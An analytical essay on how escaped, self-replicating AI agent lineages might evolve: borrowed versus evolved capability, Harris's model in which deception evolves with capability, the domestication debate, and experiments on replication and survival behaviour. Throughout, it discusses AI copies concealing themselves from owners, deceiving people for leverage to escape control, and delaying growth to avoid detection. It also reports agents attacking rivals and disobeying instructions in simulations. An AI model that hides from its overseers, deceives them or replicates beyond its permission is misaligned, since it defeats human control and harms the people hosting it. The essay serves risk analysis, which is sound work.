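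The success rate for replication can rise suddenly even when ability improves steadily, because all of its many steps have to work. Suppose replication takes 20 steps and each succeeds independently. An agent that gets each step right 87% of the time completes the sequence in about 6% of attempts, which was Opus 4's rate in the server test. At 91% per step it succeeds in about 16%, like Opus 4.5, and at 99% in about 81%, like Opus 4.6. Real agents can notice some errors and go back, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, they suggest why small models that can already do most steps might soon do the whole task. Zhou and Freeman forecast this, though they call their timing a rough estimate.

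The gap between public and private models limits what a lineage can carry. In the server test, the size of that gap depends on which private model is used for comparison. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and by early May a public model small enough to run on a single processor had matched its score of 33%. If refusals count as failures, the public model did better than GPT-5.4. But no public model in the test came near the 81% scored by Opus 4.6, which was released a month before GPT-5.4. The comparison is imperfect because the private models did the whole job in one session, while the public ones handed the copying to a second agent. The test also covers only one task, and a public model that has caught up on replication may still be well behind in other fields.

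### Getting better by changing models

A lineage that changes its base model can gain in a day capability that took the model's developer months and a great deal of money to build. The three Claude models in the server test show how large such a gain can be, since Air and colleagues gave them the same tools and task. An escaped agent that always rented the latest of these models would have had the same rise in success over nine months, even if it never improved its own files.

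Agents that run public models could switch to newer ones themselves. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent worked out that the Qwen weights were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Nobody had suggested the download. This happened most often with Opus 4.6. The weights were the same either way, so the copies were no more capable, but downloading a newer model would take much the same steps.

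If a lineage switches to a newer model that is no larger, it becomes more capable without using more memory. Copies confined to television boxes could improve each year because developers kept releasing better small models. A lineage would then be unlikely to lose ability, even under strong selection to stay small. The stealth prediction could still be correct that selection itself added no capability.

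Switching models also has risks. A prompt that works with one model may work badly with the next, and the new model may refuse to take part in replication. In the server test, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 attempts, while Qwen3.6-27B refused 11 of 59. If a copy switched to a model that always refused, it would have no offspring. Over time, selection among the models developers had made would tend to leave a lineage on capable ones that rarely refuse.

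This sorting can make borrowed capability look like the product of natural selection. Suppose 10% of copies switch to a public model that scores 60 on unfamiliar tasks, and the rest stay with one that scores 40. If the better model raises weekly fitness from 1.10 to 1.20, copies that use it will be the majority after 26 weeks, and the median score will have risen from 40 to 60. This gain falls in the selection term of the Price equation, unlike the gain from an upgrade that reaches every copy at once. Using the equation to distinguish borrowed from evolved capability therefore requires information about where each copy's model came from.

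However, the habit of looking for better models can evolve. A line of text that instructs an agent to check for new releases every month is inherited like any other line, and it would spread if it helped copies survive. The lineage would then have evolved a way to acquire capability, although the capability would still come from outside.

### Separating borrowed gains from evolved ones

Zhou and Freeman's study included a test in which the model could not change. According to 华尔街见闻, a model with 9 billion parameters had to set up another model on unfamiliar hardware. When an attempt got stuck, the system started a new instance and gave it the notes, error logs and failed strategies of its predecessor. Over six generations, the success rate rose from 45% in the first to between 61% and 84% in later ones.

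Inherited learning is enough to explain this gain. None of it was borrowed, since the weights stayed the same, and it was probably not due to selection, because each instance passed on its experience whether it had succeeded or failed. The notes concerned the task the researchers measured, so they may not have helped with anything else.

The researchers then let the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8, but its results did not improve. When something went wrong, the small model could not formulate a useful question. A tiny agent that pays for an occasional answer from a powerful model may therefore gain less than expected. The copies in Guan and colleagues' worm and in the GLM-5.2 test avoided this problem because the stronger model directed the work throughout.

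A laboratory study could start four sets of populations from the same agent to measure borrowing, inherited learning and selection separately. Two sets would keep the original base model, while agents in the other two could adopt any new public model. Within each pair, one set would lose copies according to how well those copies obtained resources and avoided removal, and the other would lose the same number at random.

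With a fixed model and random removal, any improvement would come from inherited learning, or from rewriting that happens to make prompts better, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition. Any further improvement when survival depended on performance would be due to selection. With random removal and a free choice of model, the extra gain would be borrowed. The last set would show whether selection speeds up borrowing, as in the example of the 10% that switched.

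Investigators who recovered copies from a wild lineage could not rerun its history, but they could test the ancestor's files and a descendant's files, each with both the old model and the new one. They would use tasks written after both models had finished training. Invented scores show how the results might look.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor's files | 40 | 60 |
| Descendant's files | 38 | 63 |

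The lineage's score has risen from 40 to 63. With the ancestor's files, the new model accounts for 20 points of that gain. The evolved files raise the score by 3 on the new model but lower it by 2 on the old one, presumably because the lineage adapted to the model it was using. The test of the predictions described earlier would run the descendant's files only on the ancestor's model, so it would miss the 3-point gain and make evolution appear to have slightly reduced capability. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives a reason to expect such effects, since its Polyglot agent lost most of its lead when researchers changed the model.

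This exchange requires access to the old model. If the weights are public, a stored copy is enough. Access to a rented model is harder to keep, because the provider may withdraw it or replace it at the same address, and outsiders can't run it afterwards. Investigators would have to test the ancestor's files while its model was still available, possibly before anyone knew that the lineage would last.

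## How far selection decides when agents design their own successors

Most of the biological evidence for either prediction comes from organisms whose mutations occur whether or not they would help, so only selection gives their evolution a direction. The bacteria inside planthoppers did not choose which genes to lose, and a guppy cannot choose to give its young bigger brains when predators arrive. But an agent that edits its own files can choose what to change before selection acts.

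An agent that understands its own code can choose what to change in a copy. It can keep a routine that has no use this month because it expects to need it next year, whereas a bacterium's unused genes decay even if they would be useful later. It can also pass on what it has learned, for example by giving a copy its notes. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives both design and inherited learning as reasons why AI could evolve faster than organisms.

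Copies can also take useful parts from unrelated sources. Bacteria often become resistant to an antibiotic by acquiring genes from other lineages rather than through a new mutation. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a language model might go further by predicting which function it needs to survive and then finding code that provides it.

In the Price equation, the changes that parents make to their copies belong to the transmission term, so capability could rise even where survival did not reward it. *The Selfish Machine?* argues in its abstract, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Boudry and Friederich had human developers in mind, but the argument applies equally to agents that direct their own lineages. The agents' aims, rather than the developers', would then set the direction.

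### Programs on a branching tree

Harris published a mathematical model of self-designing AI in April 2026. The model is a tree of programs in which each program branches to the successors it might design, each with its own probability. Biologists often model mutation as a random walk among similar genotypes, in which a later mutation can undo an earlier one, but Harris's tree grows in one direction only. A program's fitness is the amount of computing resources humans allocate to its descendants. In each generation, the model multiplies every program's numbers by its fitness and divides the result among its possible successors.

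A program's present fitness does not determine its success in this model, because its successors may be much better or worse than it is. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent,

*g* = lim *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞,

where *Z*(*s*) is the number of descendants that one copy has after *s* generations. The exponent is the factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. It equals the geometric mean, over the generations, of the descendants' average fitness. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 has an exponent of 1, so it never grows in the long run, although the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25.

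Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.05, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.15. A's lineage is twice as large as B's after one generation, but B's is larger from the ninth generation on. When all the exponents exist, any branch with a lower exponent than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however common it was at first.

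Average fitness need not rise in this process. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs exactly one successor, which is worse than its parent. Fitness falls towards zero because there are no alternatives to select between. Something similar could happen if every copy of an agent made the same change to its prompt, wrongly expecting it to help.

Frequent change can also favour a less fit design in ordinary biological models. Suppose one design has a fitness of 1.5 but 40% of its offspring are broken, while another has a fitness of 1.2 and only 5% are broken. The working copies of the first multiply by 0.9 per generation and those of the second by 1.14. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because a broad, low fitness peak can do better than a tall, narrow one. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

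Harris then adds a condition under which average fitness does reach the highest value available. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, *η*, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as its parent and makes only further locked copies. Fitness must also have an upper limit.

Suppose the limit on fitness is 1.20 and a tenth of every program's offspring are locked. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.18 multiply by 1.18 in each generation. All programs except those locked at a fitness above 1.15 multiply by at most 1.15. Programs with a fitness of 1.15 or less cannot exceed that rate, and unlocked programs above 1.15 lose a tenth of their offspring to locked lines, so their remaining offspring multiply by at most 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. Programs locked at a fitness above 1.15 therefore take over, and the same reasoning works for any level just below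 the limit.

Surprisingly, this means nearly the whole population ends up locked. Programs that design their own successors find the best design, but the programs that eventually fill the population no longer design anything. This result fails if fitness has no upper limit, in which case programs of very low fitness may remain a large share of the population.

Harris uses the model to examine deception. Each program has a level of genuine capability and a level of deception, which evolve independently, and its fitness is the sum of what each contributes. Fitness is therefore highest when both contributions are at their maximum, and under the locking condition, selection drives both to their highest reachable values. This resembles bturtel's expectation that escaped AIs will become both intelligent and stealthy, but it depends on both traits adding to fitness and neither limiting the other.

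### What survives when nobody allocates resources

In Harris's model, humans control fitness by deciding which programs get computing resources, though they cannot choose which successors a program designs. Harris suggests allocating those resources by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving the judges. Nobody is in a position to allocate resources this way for a lineage in the wild.

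The lineage exponent still applies in the wild, because it does not depend on who or what sets fitness. Fitness is again (1 + *b*)(1 − *d*), and the lineage that keeps this product highest over many generations does best. But the contributions of capability and deception change. Under human allocation, people give compute to agents that can prove theorems because they want theorems. In the wild, that ability raises fitness only if it helps copies multiply or last. Deceiving owners and security teams, however, lowers *d* wherever those people would otherwise delete the copies. Removing the human allocator therefore weakens the case for general capability more than the case for concealment.

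The two traits may also stop being independent. If a successor could combine the learning variant's copying rate with the quiet variant's low losses, its weekly fitness would be 2 × 0.92 = 1.84, far above the 1.10 and 1.15 of the originals. This combination is the corner of Harris's rectangle. But if rapid copying draws attention, no design can reach that corner, and selection can only favour a compromise between fast copying and low losses. A good designer might find a better compromise than blind mutation would.

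Locking would also be less reliable. An agent can easily make exact copies that never edit themselves, but their fitness stays constant only if their environment does. If the locked copies depend on a gap that a provider then closes, they all fail together, and only lineages that still design successors can respond. Selection in a changing environment would therefore not necessarily end in a population of fixed programs.

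The model also treats the number of copies as a continuous quantity, so a promising branch never dies out by chance, as it easily could in a small population. Harris leaves out communication and competition between AIs, merged code, and designs that respond to what other AIs or people do. All of these could matter for escaped agents.

### How much faster learning and search can be

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao compared three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. In their model, described earlier, a lineage does best when it takes each of two actions as often as that action is right. The chance that the first action is right rises permanently from 40% to 60%, but only one individual in 10,000 starts with the new best strategy of choosing it 60% of the time. The others still choose it 40% of the time.

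Under Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the same strategy, and the better-adapted ones slowly become more common. Under Lamarckian evolution, the less well-adapted individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit the improvement. In this example, learning closes 10% of the remaining gap between 40% and 60% in each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, an agent also tries one or more variants of its strategy, then learns from the best one. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

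Lo and Zhao measured how many generations each process took to recover 99% of the growth the population was losing through poor adaptation. The averages come from 200,000 simulations.

| Process | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Much of the delay under Darwinian selection comes from the best strategy being rare at first. With an advantage of about 8% per generation, it takes more than a hundred generations to spread from one individual in 10,000 to half the population. In this example, learning is faster in the long run only if it closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation.

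Trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, with diminishing returns. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI, which ran about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A lineage that has to find its own compute would test fewer variants. If testing one variant takes as much compute as a round of learning, then by their formula, testing one variant per generation uses the least compute in the example above. The best number of variants is also lower for harder problems, where even the best variant makes little progress. Lineages with little compute might therefore make easy improvements quickly and leave difficult skills undeveloped.

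These speeds depend on the generous assumptions that every variant moves towards the best strategy and that an outside evaluator always identifies the closest one. Escaped agents would have to judge their own variants, perhaps by whatever their training taught them to regard as an improvement. An agent trained to value high benchmark scores might keep adding skills that don't help it survive.

Lo and Zhao's model of a mistaken evaluator lets us estimate how long selection would take to correct such an error. If the evaluator's target is 55% instead of 60%, individuals that already follow the best strategy have an advantage of only 0.5% per generation over those that have reached the wrong target. Starting from one in 10,000, they would need about 1,800 generations to become half the population. A small, persistent preference for capability could therefore keep capability high for a long time,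 even if survival slightly favoured doing without it. The same would be true of a mistaken preference for staying small.

### Domesticated or feral

A dispute over whether selection in the wild is near began in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI might soon meet all the conditions for Darwinian evolution. They expect any imperfect attempt to control reproduction to select most strongly for traits that help AIs escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their example of a danger that needs no intelligence is the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

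Boudry replies that today's AI is domesticated, because companies, regulators and customers choose which systems continue, and most of them want obedient ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that many different people can copy and modify a public model, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that medieval farmers also bred crops without central control, and that a criminal who selects AIs for a harmful purpose is still a breeder.

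Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which do not help the animals escape. But developers select AIs for cognitive ability, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this will close the gap in ability that lets humans control them. Boudry, though, thinks greater ability does not bring a desire to escape, which would require either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

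In July, Müller and colleagues answered that the possible harm is too serious to wait for certainty. They argue that people can evaluate complex AIs only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also think that AIs could use deception to gain leverage over people, then use that leverage to copy themselves with inherited differences and escape controlled breeding.

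In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that a blanket appeal to precaution ignores what society loses by avoiding a technology. Boudry adds that breeders judged dogs by their outward traits for millennia without understanding the genes behind them. Boudry also argues that a chatbot gains nothing from an apparent deception, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works. That may be true of a chatbot whose developers decide its future, but it would not be true in the wild, where copies that mislead their hosts last longer.

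The two sides agree about more than the exchange suggests. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how near such a population is. Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

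Boudry's estimate of thousands of generations is less reassuring if agents can copy themselves quickly. A thousand generations would take 19 years at one a week, but about five weeks at the pace of the worldwide chain of copies in Air and colleagues' experiment. Agents that design their successors might also need far fewer generations than blind selection does. But the servers in that experiment had no defences, and no lineage has kept up such a pace outside the laboratory.

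Domestication could still influence what happens after an escape. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, but that many have returned to it anyway. A reader of Boudry's essay says that feral dogs keep many traits people bred into their ancestors, and are more likely to lick a person than to bite. An escaped agent would likewise start with the habits its developers had trained into it. If it designed its successors, those habits would influence which changes it considered improvements, and so might last longer than they would under blind mutation.

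### Agents that adapt without evolving

Agents can change their strategy when resources run short even if no lineage replaces another. *OpenLife* followed six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a smaller local model, Gemma 4. Each call to a model cost money, and an agent whose budget ran out would stop. The agents moved from posting in bulk to distinctive writing and began recording how much they trusted each contact. None had offspring during the study, so selection between lineages cannot explain these changes.

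Humans helped the agents a great deal by creating accounts, repairing failures and adding tools, often at the agents' request. When one agent was spending most of its daily budget on waking every five minutes and going back to sleep, the researchers lengthened the interval. Agents could not set it themselves until later.

The researchers also paid for the agents' survival. The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day. The book sale mentioned earlier brought in $5, a third of a day's allowance, and was the only independent income the study reports.

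Even the agents' interest in surviving came partly from the researchers. The software had a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April, the researchers removed it and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Unprompted activity then rose steeply. The researchers think the new instructions probably caused much of the rise, but they made other changes during the same period and cannot separate the effects.

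*OpenLife* reports that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much worse at finding the ones it must solve to keep itself running. This counts against the capability prediction, since general ability raises fitness only if an agent applies it to survival. Newer models may do better, and part of the difficulty was that the internet offered agents few ways to open an account or earn money.

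An earlier simulation gives cleaner evidence about scarcity. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30 by 30 grid containing energy sources. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could share energy, kill others for their energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. Their instructions described these rules but did not tell them to survive. The design resembles Sugarscape, a simulation of simple agents that compete for resources.

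In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and the two Gemini models attacked in 50%. Neither of the Claude models attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. Because one sentence changed its behaviour so much, the attacks are weak evidence of a fixed instinct for survival.

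In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both cases. All the reported rates are multiples of one sixth, so each condition probably had only six trials, and the models are now old.

All the agents in these tests had the same standing instructions, so inherited differences in their prompts cannot explain why they behaved differently when resources were scarce. If copies in the wild started to use less compute, investigators should therefore not assume that frugal variants had replaced wasteful ones. The same copies might have become frugal when resources ran short and could become wasteful again. Biologists deal with this problem by taking plants from different places and growing them in one garden. Investigators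 could similarly give earlier and later copies identical resources and see whether their compute use still differed.

### Staying small in order to grow later

Foresight could produce a strategy that selection would penalise at first. Suppose an agent plans to stay small for 20 weeks while it saves money for better hardware. Its lineage stays the same size during that time, then multiplies by 1.30 a week. A rival without a plan multiplies by 1.10 a week throughout. If they start with equal numbers, the patient lineage has only 13% of the copies after 20 weeks but is ahead by week 32. Its lineage exponent was higher from the start, but its early growth would not have shown this.

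Selection among the copies can undermine the plan. Suppose that each week one waiting copy in a thousand abandons the plan and begins to multiply by 1.10 a week. About 5% of the lineage would have stopped waiting after 20 weeks, and nearly 60% after a year. The copies could prevent this by checking one another's files against the original plan, but then, like Harris's locked copies, they could not revise the plan if it turned out to be wrong.

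Long waits are also risky because rivals may fill the available machines, or owners may find the waiting copies before they have saved enough. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, most agents reproduced soon after they had the energy to do so, but a substantial minority built up larger reserves first. That resembles saving for later, though the agents could remember only three steps back, and the study does not report whether the savers left more descendants.

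Foresight supports parts of both predictions. An agent that expects its owner to look for heavy compute use can reduce its footprint before anyone deletes a copy, so concealment could spread without generations of copies being deleted first. The agent could also deliberately make small, simple copies and send them to hosts that could not run anything larger. But an agent that plans ahead also has reason to keep abilities it does not yet need. It can store a better model without running it, or keep money to rent one, so a small footprint would no longer imply low capability.

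Foresight therefore weakens the claim that capability will stay flat more than the claim that copies will hide, but only in lineages that can still plan. If selection for low resource use replaces a good model with one that can barely install a copy, later generations lose the foresight that might have reversed the change. From then on, they evolve much more like the bacteria and viruses in the biological cases.

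Measuring only a lineage's footprint would not distinguish a patient lineage from a permanently small one. The proposed test of the median copy could distinguish them if investigators counted stored models and savings as part of what a copy inherits. They would still have to subtract borrowed capability, including any gained by spending savings on a stronger rented model.
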